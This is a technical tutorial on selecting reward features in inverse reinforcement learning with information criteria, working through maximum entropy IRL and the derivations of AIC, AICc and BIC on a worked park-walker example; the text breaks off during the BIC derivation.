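# Choosing Reward Features in Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Information Criteria

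## Inverse reinforcement learning and the choice of reward features

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent wants from its recorded behaviour, by finding a reward function that would account for that behaviour. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes this function as given and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) poses the IRL problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

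Most IRL methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties such as distance travelled or fuel burnt, and estimate the weights. A person usually chooses the features, and may leave out something important or include something useless. Information criteria, which statisticians developed to choose between models of different sizes, can be used to compare lists of features. They score each list by how well its fitted reward explains the observed behaviour, minus a penalty for the number of weights.

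### States, policies and demonstrations

IRL models behaviour as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent makes a sequence of choices and the world responds partly by chance. An MDP has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. An MDP also has a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

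A policy is a rule for acting: for each state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. The value of a policy is the discounted reward it collects on average,

V = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats. The demonstrator is the person or agent whose behaviour the analyst has watched, and the demonstrations are the recorded states and actions. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the IRL problem in these terms: take an MDP with the reward function missing, add the demonstrations, and find the reward that best explains them.

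Because many rewards make the same behaviour optimal, the result of IRL depends on what "best explains" means. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so "explains" any behaviour. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to each, also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, at least in the standard setting, where the process never ends early. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this "reward ambiguity" and treats the various IRL algorithms as different ways of adding structure to resolve it. A fixed list of features is part of that structure.

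Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the optimal policy in an MDP almost always picks a single action in each state. Real people make different choices when they face the same situation twice, and a model that requires strict optimality gives such behavior a probability of zero. Economists solve this by assuming that the person sees things the observer cannot, which makes the choices look random to the observer. IRL researchers more often add a bonus for randomness to the reward. Under standard assumptions, both approaches lead to the same formula, in which better actions are more probable and none is certain. The all-zero reward then no longer explains all behavior, because it predicts that every available action is equally likely.

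### Why infer a reward at all

The usual argument for recovering a reward is that it carries over to new situations. Copying the demonstrator's actions is enough if the aim is only to reproduce behaviour in familiar ones. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell, who call the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi explain that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward stays the same and the analyst can work out a new policy from it. If a city closes a footpath, for example, knowing that a walker dislikes long detours still helps predict her route around the closure, while a record of her usual turns does not.

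Economists want to know people's preferences for much the same reason. Rawat and Rust describe work by Gillingham and colleagues on Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and has hardly varied the tax, so past behaviour alone gives little guide to what a lower tax would do. The group estimated car owners' preferences and then computed how they would behave under other tax rates. Rawat and Rust also describe a machine-learning project that used 110 million trips from Google Maps data to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent, and Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application of IRL.

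All of this depends on recovering the right reward, or one close to it. If the reward fits the old park for the wrong reasons, the same errors will carry over to the new park.

The more ambitious proposal is that machines could learn human values this way, by watching people instead of following written rules. That makes the choice of features more important, though IRL papers tend to discuss it only briefly.

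### Someone has to pick the features

In symbols, the weighted sum is

r(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … ,

where φ is the list of reward features and w the list of reward weights. If a route is three units long and crosses one flower bed, and the weights are −1 per unit of length and −0.5 per flower bed (made-up numbers), the reward for taking it is −3.5.

Because the reward is linear in the features φ, a policy's value is a weighted sum of the amounts of each feature it accumulates on average, with the same weights as the reward. Two policies that accumulate equal average amounts of every feature therefore have equal value, whatever the weights. Fitting the weights more carefully cannot separate them, because φ leaves out whatever distinguishes them.

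A reward that is linear in its features can still be nonlinear in the state and action, because features can be any function of them. For example, a car's squared speed can be a feature, just as its speed can. According to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026), Ng and Russell originally argued for the linear form because it keeps the computation feasible and leaves the nonlinear part to the features. This simplifies the algorithm but leaves the hard part to whoever chooses the features.

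*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, allows reward features to be either terms that a person designs or representations that a neural network has already learned. Shi and Knox show how a person might design them for a car trip. They start with what a passenger might ask for ("avoid traffic", "drive smoothly"), ask why each item matters, and arrive at objectives such as minimising time, cost, collisions and discomfort. They then choose a measure for each objective. They measure time as trip duration in seconds, cost in dollars, collisions by peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and discomfort by a satisfaction score. The last two measures are stand-ins, and a different designer could reasonably have picked others. Shi and Knox also cite studies finding that even experienced practitioners commonly reach their reward functions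 by trial and error.

A recorded walk has countless properties, such as its length, its slope, the minutes spent in shade and the number of dogs met, so the recordings alone don't determine which properties to use as reward features. An algorithm can choose from a list of candidates, but somebody has to supply the list or a procedure for generating it.

### A case from the study of cultural values

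In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of learning values by observation to altruism. They recruited 300 people in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino, to play a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. Each player made onion soups on one side of a kitchen. In the round that supplied the training data, the player stood close to the onions, while the chef on the other side (in fact a bot) had to walk a long way to fetch them. Players could leave onions for the other chef on a "cooperation bridge", but this took time and so reduced the number of soups they could make themselves. In that round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14.

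The researchers then cut the recordings into 2,958 short traces, each running from the moment a player picked up an onion to the moment the player put it down, and ran IRL on them. They described every game state by nine features, which take 18 numbers to write out: the agent's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove, its orientation, its place on the shortest path to the stove, whether it has an onion, whether the other agent has one, whether one is on the bridge, and whether there are onions in the pot. They picked these by heuristics, because the features carry information useful for solving the task, and tuned the choice in the light of training results. (Their reward is a small neural network over the features and not a weighted sum, but the network has only those 18 numbers to work with.)

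The learned rewards differed in the expected direction. On a scale where onions in the pot are worth 1, the other agent's having an onion was worth 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. The authors then used these two values in a new game about donating money, and the agent with the Latino group's values donated more often. However, they matched onions to money by hand and left testing the donation game on real people to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the prediction holds for the groups themselves.

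What the reward can express depends heavily on the list of features. Only two of the nine features, the onion on the bridge and the onion in the other agent's hands, refer directly to helping. Without them, the reward would have had to express generosity through the agent's position near the bridge, if it could express it at all. The agent's orientation takes up four of the 18 numbers, though it is not obvious that anyone cares about it. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that hand-crafted features can introduce bias and that theirs were specific to this game. Heuristics may well have worked fine here, but they don't measure whether orientation was worth including, and tuning features on training results favours whatever happens to fit.

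### The walker in the park

All the arithmetic in a much smaller example can be done by hand. A walker in a park repeatedly chooses between two routes, and an observer has recorded 300 of these choices. In each choice, the routes differ in only one respect.

| Difference between the two routes | Choices | What the walker did |
|---|---|---|
| One is shorter by one unit of length | 100 | Took the shorter route 80 times |
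| One crosses a flower bed | 100 | Avoided the flower bed 60 times |
| One passes a painted fence | 100 | Took the route past the fence 53 times |

This is a very simple MDP. Each choice is a state with two actions, and it doesn't affect anything that happens later, so the discount factor plays no role. There are three candidate features: the length of the route, a number that is 1 if the route crosses a flower bed and 0 otherwise, and a similar number for the fence. The problem is to determine which of these belong in the walker's reward.

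Any combination of the three features could be right, including none of them, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 feature sets to consider. Each is a statistical model, a family of predictions about what the walker will do, with one prediction for each setting of the weights. The model with length alone can represent walkers who care a lot or a little about distance, but all of them are as likely to cross a flower bed as to take an equally long route round it. Adding the flower-bed feature extends the family to walkers who avoid flower beds or seek them out. Qu, He and colleagues (2023) formalise the problem this way in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*. Each feature set defines its own class of reward functions, and the analyst has to select both a class and a reward function within it, a choice they call "nontrivial and experience-dependent".

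### Too few features and too many

With length as the only feature, the model predicts 50 flower-bed avoidances out of 100 whatever the weight. If the walker dislikes treading on flowers, this model underfits, and more data will not help because no reward in the class can represent the dislike. With all three features, the model can fit the 53 walks past the fence exactly, and it will predict 53 per cent for the next hundred walks as well. If the walker pays no attention to fences, the extra three points are due to chance, and the model overfits by including the fence feature, which makes its future predictions slightly worse.

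Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) compared feature sets on three standard control problems in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They recorded demonstrations from an agent trained on the true reward, ran IRL with each feature set, trained a new agent on each recovered reward, and measured how much true reward it earned. The candidate features were the state variables, such as positions and speeds, and all their squares and pairwise products, giving 14 features for a system with four state variables. The "selected" column shows results for the features their method chose automatically from these candidates. Higher numbers are better throughout.

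| Task | State variables only | All candidates | Hand-picked | Selected | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −467.78 | −220.81 | −214.13 | −216.84 | −156.99 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 8.4 | 114.71 | 92.86 | 454.9 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −500 | −132.32 | −500 | −134.64 | −73.50 |

The state variables alone failed on every task, which is consistent with their being unable to express the reward. The hand-picked features worked only on the pendulum, even after several rounds of attempts to improve them.

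The case against too many features is weaker. Using every candidate feature gave poor results on CartPole but worked about as well as the selected set on the other two tasks. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise or spurious correlations explain the CartPole result. They also scored trained agents, so some of the gap could come from the training. The table is good evidence that the choice of features matters, but only suggestive evidence that the extra features hurt performance.

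### Why the best fit cannot settle it

Fitting each of the eight models and keeping the one that gives the recorded choices the highest probability can never reject a feature. That probability is called the likelihood, and its highest value over all settings of the weights is the maximised likelihood.

The model with length and flower bed features is nested in the larger model that adds the fence, because the two make exactly the same predictions when the fence weight is zero. The larger model can therefore match the smaller model's maximum likelihood, and a nonzero fence weight may improve on it. In general, adding a feature to a nested model never lowers the maximised likelihood.

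Adding a useless feature usually improves the fit by chance. The best fence weight is exactly zero only if the walker passes the fence exactly 50 times in 100, and a walker who ignores fences has only about an 8% chance of doing that. In the other 92% of cases, including the fence improves the fit. The same is true of the colour of the gate and the day of the week, so an analyst who chose features by fit alone would usually keep them all.

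The comparison needs to allow for how much improvement luck produces. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives a split at least as uneven as 53 to 47 about 62 per cent of the time, so the fence result is little evidence of a preference. A split at least as uneven as 80 to 20 happens about once in a billion tries, so length almost certainly matters. For the flower bed, at 60 to 40, the figure is just under 6 per cent. That could reflect a mild dislike of trampling flowers or just luck, and reasonable people could disagree about which.

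The usual remedy is to add a penalty for complexity to the measure of fit. Qu and colleagues base their penalty on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. For a weighted sum of features, the penalty grows with the number of features and shrinks with the number of demonstrations. Two older criteria require only the maximised likelihood and simple counts. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of fitted parameters and ln L is the logarithm of the maximised likelihood, and a lower score is better. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is k ln n − 2 ln L, where n is the number of observations, so the penalty for each extra weight increases with the amount of data.

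## Fitting a reward to each feature set

AIC and BIC both use the maximised log-likelihood, ln L, so each candidate feature set needs a model that assigns the demonstrations a probability. A reward function by itself only ranks routes and actions. Maximum entropy IRL adds a rule that turns rewards into probabilities, then fits the feature weights to make the demonstrations as probable as possible.

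### From a reward to a probability

Abbeel and Ng proposed looking for behaviour that accumulates the same average amount of each feature as the demonstrator's. Many different mixtures of routes can have the same averages, and their proposal doesn't determine which to choose. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) chose the mixture with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as possible while still matching the averages. This avoids favouring any route more than the averages require.

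The formula follows in a few lines. Let τ be a trajectory (a whole sequence of states and actions) and φ(τ) its feature counts, which are the features added up over all its steps. The task is to choose probabilities P(τ) that maximise the entropy, −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ), on two conditions: the average Σ P(τ) φ(τ) must equal the demonstrator's, and the probabilities must sum to 1. Attach a list of multipliers w to the condition on averages and a multiplier c to the condition on the sum, and set the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero:

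−ln P(τ) − 1 + w·φ(τ) + c = 0.

Solving for P(τ) gives

P(τ) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = Σ exp(w·φ(τ′)) over all possible trajectories τ′.

The multipliers w are the reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, about 2.72. The normalising sum Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2019) uses a road network with four routes, of lengths 2, 3, 4 and 6. With a weight of −1 per unit of length, Z is e⁻² + e⁻³ + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶ = 0.206. The shortest route has probability 0.135 / 0.206 = 0.657, and the longest has probability 0.012.

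For N recorded trajectories, the log-likelihood is the sum of their log-probabilities:

ln L(w) = Σ w·φ(τᵢ) − N ln Z(w).

The gradient of the log-likelihood gives the direction in which to change the weights. It equals the observed average feature counts minus the average counts the model expects at the current weights, all multiplied by N. If the demonstrator covers less distance than the model expects, the next step lowers the weight on distance. The search stops when the observed and expected counts agree, which is the condition the derivation began with. When each action has only one possible outcome, the log-likelihood has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck.

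Adding up Z route by route is hopeless in a real city. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a map with over 300,000 road segments, using 22 features such as miles of each road type and numbers of left turns. They computed the expected counts by working backwards from the destination, and the four-route network shows how this works. A traveller at node 1 can reach the destination directly by a road of length 2 or one of length 6, or can first go to node 2, one unit away. From node 2 the destination is 2 units away directly, or 3 by way of another node. Let V be the logarithm of the summed exp(reward) of all routes onward from a node. Then

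V(2) = ln(e⁻² + e⁻³) = −1.687,

V(1) = ln(e⁻² + e⁻⁶ + e^(−1 − 1.687)) = −1.580.

The recursion gives V(1) = ln Z without listing complete routes. It also gives the probability of each step. The traveller goes to node 2 with probability 0.331 and then straight to the destination with probability 0.731, so the route has probability 0.242, the same as the trajectory formula gives. Zimmermann and Frejinger then add a road that lets the traveller go in circles. There are now infinitely many routes, but the values exp(V) still solve a small set of linear equations, and the original four routes keep 97 per cent of the probability.

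### When actions have uncertain outcomes

When the outcomes of actions are partly random, the entropy of whole trajectories includes the world's randomness as well as the demonstrator's. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that maximising this entropy favours actions with uncertain, possibly risky outcomes. Suppose one action yields a reward of 0 for certain and another yields +1 or −1 with equal chance. The approximation that Ziebart and colleagues used for random transitions weights each action by its average exp(reward), which is 1 for the safe action and (e + e⁻¹)/2 ≈ 1.54 for the gamble. The model therefore gives the gamble a probability of 61 per cent, although both actions have the same average reward.

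Ziebart and other colleagues fixed this in 2010 by maximising causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choice of action, given the state it is in when it chooses. The solution is a pair of equations known as the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summing over the available actions.

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and continuing from wherever it leads, and p(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability. The ordinary Bellman equation for an optimal agent uses the largest Q in place of the logarithm of the sum, which is a smoothed maximum. The probability of an action is then

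π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The gamble and the safe action now have the same Q, so each has probability one half. Equal rewards do not always make actions equally likely, because an action that leaves more routes open leads to states with a higher V. Even when the reward is zero everywhere, actions are equally likely only if they lead to the same expected V, as they do in the park.

The probability of everything in the demonstrations is a product of two kinds of terms, the demonstrator's action probabilities and the world's transition probabilities. In logarithms,

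ln(probability of the data) = Σ ln π(a | s) + Σ ln p(s′ | s, a).

The transition sum contains neither weights nor features. If it is −500, it lowers every feature set's log-likelihood by 500 and doesn't change the differences between them. An analyst who knows the transition probabilities, or has estimated them once beforehand, can therefore drop this sum and use Σ ln π(a | s) as ln L. The transition probabilities still affect Q, because an agent's choices depend on where it expects to end up, so all feature sets must use the same ones. If the analyst instead estimates the transition probabilities jointly with the weights, the estimates can differ between feature sets, and the sum no longer cancels. Rawat and Rust call the expression with transitions the full likelihood and the one without them the partial likelihood.

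Discounting complicates the fit. With γ = 1 and deterministic transitions, the terms ln π along a trajectory add up to its reward minus V at its starting state, so the gradient is again observed minus expected feature counts. With γ below 1, IRL programs usually match discounted counts, which maximises a log-likelihood that gives later choices less weight. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) uses this discounted version. Random transitions add a further discrepancy because the observed counts partly reflect chance. AIC and BIC require the sum of ln π with every choice at full weight, so it is safer to maximise that sum directly than to match counts.

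### The same model in economics and transport research

Economists used this likelihood well before IRL researchers did. In a dynamic discrete choice model of the kind John Rust introduced in 1987, a person picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is what the observer can't see. If the ε(a) are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the person picks action a with probability exp(Q(s, a)) divided by the sum of exp(Q) over all the actions, which is the same π as before.

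*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves the equivalence in full. When the Gumbel draws have mean zero and unit scale, and the entropy bonus has weight 1, the two models have the same Q, policy and distribution over trajectories. We therefore can't tell from recorded behaviour, however much we have, whether a person has hidden reasons, as in the economist's model, or likes to randomise, as in the IRL researcher's. This is convenient for comparing feature sets, because ln L doesn't depend on which explanation is true.

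Transport researchers arrived at a special case in a third way, through the recursive logit model that Fosgerau and colleagues proposed in 2013. In this model, a traveller chooses one road link after another until reaching the destination, with no discounting and deterministic transitions. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (2025) describes it as a specific case of dynamic discrete choice, and Zimmermann and Frejinger call Ziebart's 2008 model equivalent to it. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) agree that all three models share the soft Bellman recursion under stated assumptions, but warn that this doesn't make a learned reward and an economist's utility interchangeable. They point out that matching today's routes is not enough to predict the effects of a toll or a road closure.

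*Route choice on a synthetic road network* (2026), from the software package econirl, simulated trips on a network of 25 nodes using a reward with three features and true weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0. Over 30 repetitions, a standard econometric method and maximum causal entropy IRL returned the same average weights of 1.024, 0.495 and 0.990.

The equivalence matters in practice because economists and transport researchers have long used likelihood to compare specifications of the reward. For example, Rust's 1987 study of when a bus company replaced its engines fitted several formulas for maintenance costs and compared their log-likelihoods. IRL researchers can use the same algorithms too. The standard one is the nested fixed point algorithm, in which an outer loop adjusts the weights and an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equations again for each setting of the weights. This takes a lot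 of computing time when there are many candidate feature sets, and the time depends heavily on the form of the model. Zimmermann and Frejinger list an application to cyclists' routes in which a 14-parameter recursive logit model took one hour to fit, while a 15-parameter version that allows for correlations between similar routes took 336 hours.

A shortcut by the economists Hotz and Miller avoids the inner loop by estimating the action probabilities directly from the data. For a reward linear in K features, it requires solving a system of linear equations only K + 1 times. Rawat and Rust note that its weights are noisier than those of the full method. A refinement repeats the procedure with updated probabilities and, if it converges, gives the same weights as full maximum likelihood. The repetition is worthwhile when using an information criterion, which assumes that ln L is at its maximum.

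### The walker's weights

The park example needs none of this machinery. The walker's choices have no later consequences, so Q is just the reward of the route. If the two routes differ by one unit of a single feature with weight w, the walker takes the route with more of that feature with probability

exp(w) / (1 + exp(w)).

Counting units saved is easier than counting length. The walker took the shorter route 80 times in 100. At a weight of 0, the expected count is 50, so the gradient is 80 − 50 = 30 and the weight should rise. At a weight of 1, the expected count is 73.1, which is still too low. The observed and expected counts are equal when the probability of the shorter route is 0.8, and solving the formula for w gives the log-odds, ln(80/20) = 1.386. The reward weight on length itself is therefore −1.386 per unit.

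The same calculation applies to the other two features. The walker crossed the flower bed 40 times and avoided it 60 times, which gives ln(40/60) = −0.405. She passed the fence 53 times out of 100, which gives ln(53/47) = 0.120.

| Feature | Fitted weight | ln L of its 100 choices, weight fixed at 0 | ln L at the fitted weight | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (per unit saved) | 1.386 | −69.31 | −50.04 | 19.27 |
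| Flower bed | −0.405 | −69.31 | −67.30 | 2.01 |
| Painted fence | 0.120 | −69.31 | −69.13 | 0.18 |

Without the matching feature, the model gives each route a probability of 0.5 in 100 choices, so ln L = 100 ln 0.5 = −69.31 for those choices. Because the two routes in each choice differ in only one feature, a feature's fitted weight is the same in every feature set that contains it, and all eight maximised log-likelihoods can be found by addition. With no features, ln L is −207.94, and with length and the flower bed it is −207.94 + 19.27 + 2.01 = −186.66. In real demonstrations, routes rarely differ in only one feature. When shorter routes also tend to be shadier, adding shade to the feature set changes the weight on length, so each feature set needs its own fit.

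Ratios of weights are often easier to interpret than the weights themselves. Here the ratio is 0.405 / 1.386 = 0.29, so under the fitted reward, the walker would walk about 0.29 units farther to avoid a flower bed.

### What can spoil the comparison

Adding the flower bed raises ln L by 2.01, and adding the fence raises it by 0.18. An error of a few units in one candidate's log-likelihood can change which features are selected for the walker's reward, though it hardly matters if the only aim is to imitate her.

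Some popular IRL methods have no usable likelihood. Maximum-margin planning chooses weights under which the demonstrated route beats every alternative by a margin, but it doesn't assign probabilities to routes. On the Pittsburgh taxi data, the routes it predicted shared 75.3 per cent of their distance with the real ones, close to the 78.8 per cent of maximum entropy IRL, but Ziebart and colleagues could not include a log-probability for it in their comparison. Adversarial methods train a policy against a classifier that separates its behaviour from the demonstrator's. The classifier's loss depends as much on the classifier as on the reward, and although the trained policy does assign probabilities to actions, they are not guaranteed to give the highest likelihood its feature set allows. Rawat and Rust list an adversarial estimator among the methods that don't use a likelihood. An analyst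 can test a method by checking whether the program can output the probability of each available action in a few recorded states. If it can't, or if the probabilities in each state don't sum to 1, there is no ln L to put in the formula. Even if they do, the weights should come from maximising that likelihood. An analyst who likes the features an adversarial method has produced can keep them fixed and refit the weights by maximum causal entropy.

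All candidates also need the same rule for turning rewards into probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues compared their maximum entropy rule with an older one, used in Bayesian IRL, under which an action's probability depends only on the best route after it. With the same road features, the average log-probability of a path was −6.85 under maximum entropy and −7.91 under the older rule. Since the choice rule alone made a difference of about one unit per path, a comparison of feature sets that mixed the two rules would mostly reflect the difference between the rules. The paper is inconsistent about whether these paths came from the training data.

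Errors in the normalising sum Z are harder to notice, because a program can return a precise-looking number that is wrong. When there are too many trajectories to sum over, methods such as guided cost learning estimate Z from a sample. ln Z enters the log-likelihood once for every demonstration, so errors in it add up. With 300 demonstrations that share a starting point, overestimating Z by 1 per cent lowers ln L by 300 × ln 1.01, or 3.0 units, which is more than the entire margin in favour of the flower-bed feature. Sampling also biases ln L upwards, because even if the estimate of Z is right on average, its logarithm is too low on average.

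Leaving routes out of the sum does more damage. Zimmermann and Frejinger simulated travellers who could take any of 15 routes and whose true weight on travel time was −2.00. They fitted the model with different sets of routes in the normalising sum, always including the route the traveller took.

| Routes in the normalising sum | Fitted weight on travel time (standard error) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.35 (0.59) |
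| 8 | 2.00 (0.37) |
| 12 | −2.06 (0.17) |
| All 15 | −2.15 (0.16) |
| All, by the backward recursion | −2.15 (0.15) |

With 5 or 8 routes, the fitting algorithm failed to converge, and the estimates implied that travellers preferred longer journeys. An omitted route entered the sum only when someone took it, so it seemed to be chosen every time it was available. Known corrections for the way the routes were sampled can repair the estimates, but computing Z exactly by the backward recursion is best wherever the problem is small enough. Where it isn't, the analyst can test the sampling code on a smaller version of the problem with a known answer, then repeat the real calculation with fresh samples and again with twice as many. Across these runs, the differences in ln L between candidates should change by much less than the gaps used to choose between them.

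Stopping the optimiser early has a similar effect. If the search for the walker's length weight stopped at 1.0 instead of 1.386, ln L would be 1.29 units too low. Larger feature sets usually take longer to fit, so early stopping tends to favour smaller ones. A program's convergence message is a poor guide. In econirl's simulation, the IRL fits reported convergence in only 2 of 30 runs, even though their average weights matched those of the econometric method, which reported it in all 30. Comparing nested feature sets is a better check. If the program reports a lower ln L for the larger set, at least one fit is wrong. Starting the larger fit from the smaller one's weights, with the new weight at zero, prevents this failure. The gradient at the end of the search should also be close to zero. Regularisation, which pulls weights towards zero to steady the estimates, also leaves ln L below its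 maximum, so it should be switched off in the final fit for an information criterion.

Finally, the candidates may not be fitted to the same data. Suppose the observer forgot to note the gradient of the path on 10 of the 300 walks, and the software silently drops those walks whenever slope is in the feature set. Ten coin-toss choices contribute −6.93 to the log-likelihood, so dropping them gives the sets with slope an unearned advantage of almost 7 units. The discount factor can also differ, since analysts sometimes fix it in advance and sometimes estimate it. If it varies between candidates by accident, the comparison partly reflects differences in assumed patience. Analysts can quickly test for missing data by setting all the weights to zero in every candidate. The candidates are then all the same model and must give the same log-likelihood, which in the park is −207.94. This test can miss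 a difference in discount factor, which may have no effect on the predictions when the reward is zero, so the analyst should compare those settings directly.

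## Scoring the feature sets with AIC and BIC

AIC and BIC penalise each extra weight by different amounts because their creators had different aims. Hirotugu Akaike, who published AIC in the early 1970s, wanted to know how well a fitted model would predict new data, while Gideon Schwarz, who published BIC in 1978, wanted to find the model with the highest probability of being true.

### AIC estimates how well a model will predict

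Akaike measured a model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true process. For a single choice, where action a has true probability p(a) and the model gives it probability q(a), the divergence is

D = Σ p(a) ln[p(a) / q(a)].

If the walker really avoids flower beds 60 per cent of the time and the model predicts 50 per cent, D is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.020. The divergence is zero when the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise.

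Splitting the logarithm gives D = Σ p(a) ln p(a) − Σ p(a) ln q(a). The first sum is the same for every model, so the model with the smallest divergence has the largest second sum, which is the average log-probability it assigns to new choices. The analyst can't compute that average without knowing p, but can use ln L, the log-probability of the recorded choices, as a substitute. This substitute is too high because the analyst tuned the weights to those same choices.

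The painted fence shows how much ln L overstates a model's performance on new data. Suppose the walker ignores fences and passed this one 53 times in 100 by luck. The fitted model predicts 53 per cent, which raises the log-likelihood of the recorded choices by 0.18 compared with a model that predicts 50 per cent. The next 100 choices will split evenly on average, so the fitted model's expected log-likelihood on them is 50 ln 0.53 + 50 ln 0.47 = −69.50, compared with −69.31 for the 50 per cent model. The fitted model is therefore expected to do worse by 0.18, as much as it appeared to gain on the recorded choices. Over many repetitions of the experiment, the apparent gain from a useless weight and the real loss each average about half a unit, so ln L is too high by about one unit.

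The general argument follows the same steps. Let w* be the weights that bring the model closest to the true process, ŵ the fitted weights, and d = ŵ − w* the error in the fit. Let H be the curvature of the log-likelihood (its matrix of second derivatives with the sign reversed), which is large when the data pin the weights down tightly. Near its peak the log-likelihood is roughly a parabola, so

recorded data: ln L(ŵ) ≈ ln L(w*) + ½ d·Hd,

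new data, on average: ln L′(ŵ) ≈ ln L′(w*) − ½ d·Hd.

The correction changes sign because ŵ is the peak for the recorded data, while w* is the peak for the average new data set. Since w* doesn't depend on the recorded data, ln L(w*) and ln L′(w*) are equal on average, and the overstatement is the average of d·Hd. In large samples, if the model contains the true process, the errors d follow a normal distribution with covariance H⁻¹. Then d·Hd is a sum of k squared standard normal variables, where k is the number of weights. Each square averages 1, so the sum averages k.

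Subtracting k from ln L removes the bias. Multiplying the result by −2 gives

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

The factor of −2 does not affect the ranking. It is a convention that puts AIC on the same scale as the likelihood-ratio test, an older method for comparing nested models.

This derivation assumes plenty of data for each weight and a model that can come close to the truth. Takeuchi worked out in 1976 what replaces k when the model is misspecified. The data must also determine every weight, and the peak must lie inside the range the analyst allows. If the analyst rules out negative fence weights, for example, a useless fence feature will get a weight of exactly zero about half the time. The average bias from that feature is then about half a unit, so AIC's penalty for it is twice what it should be. Finally, the derivation applies to a feature set that the analyst fixed in advance. Picking the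 best of many sets adds a further bias.

### AICc and small samples

Statisticians can calculate the bias exactly for a linear regression with normal errors. The model's k parameters are k − 1 coefficients and the error variance σ². Fitting the coefficients makes the residuals too small, so the estimated variance σ̂² is too small as well. With n observations, the ratio σ²/σ̂² averages n/(n − k − 1).

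Leaving out terms that are the same for both, −2 ln L is exactly n on the recorded data. On new data it averages (n + k − 1) times that ratio, with n coming from the noise and k − 1 from the mistakes in the coefficients. The difference is

(n + k − 1) n/(n − k − 1) − n = 2kn/(n − k − 1).

Using this in place of AIC's 2k gives the corrected criterion,

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1).

Sugiura proposed AICc for linear regression in 1978, and Hurvich and Tsai extended it to more kinds of model from 1989. For the walker's three-feature model, the extra penalty is only 0.08 with 300 choices, but it would be 1.5 with 20. Burnham and Anderson, whose 2002 textbook did much to popularise AIC, recommend AICc whenever there are fewer than about 40 observations per parameter, and the park data have at least 100 per parameter.

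AICc's formula was derived for regression, whereas maximum entropy IRL predicts choices between actions and has no error variance to estimate. The exact correction for such a model depends on the true choice probabilities, so it can't be calculated from n and k alone. Small samples of choices can also make the best-fitting weights infinite, a problem that regression doesn't have. For example, a walker who takes the shorter route 80 per cent of the time will take it on every trip in about a third of five-trip samples. The best-fitting length weight is then infinite, and the fitted model gives the longer route a probability of zero. A small addition to the penalty doesn't fix this, so the analyst needs more data or a prior that keeps the weights finite. With a prior, however, the fit is no longer the plain maximum likelihood fit that AIC assumes.

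### BIC approximates the probability of a model

Schwarz started from Bayes' theorem. If an analyst considers several models equally plausible beforehand, their probabilities after seeing the data are proportional to their marginal likelihoods. A model's marginal likelihood is the probability it gives the data averaged over all possible weights, each counted according to a prior distribution π(w):

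p(data) = ∫ L(w) π(w) dw.

This average penalises complexity without a separate penalty term. If a model includes a weight for flower beds, its prior covers values from strong dislike to strong liking, and most of those values predict the recorded choices badly, which lowers the average.

The integral is usually hard, but Laplace's method gives an approximation. With a lot of data, L(w) is close to a bell curve around ŵ, with curvature nI, where I is the average curvature that one observation contributes. Integrating the bell curve over k weights gives

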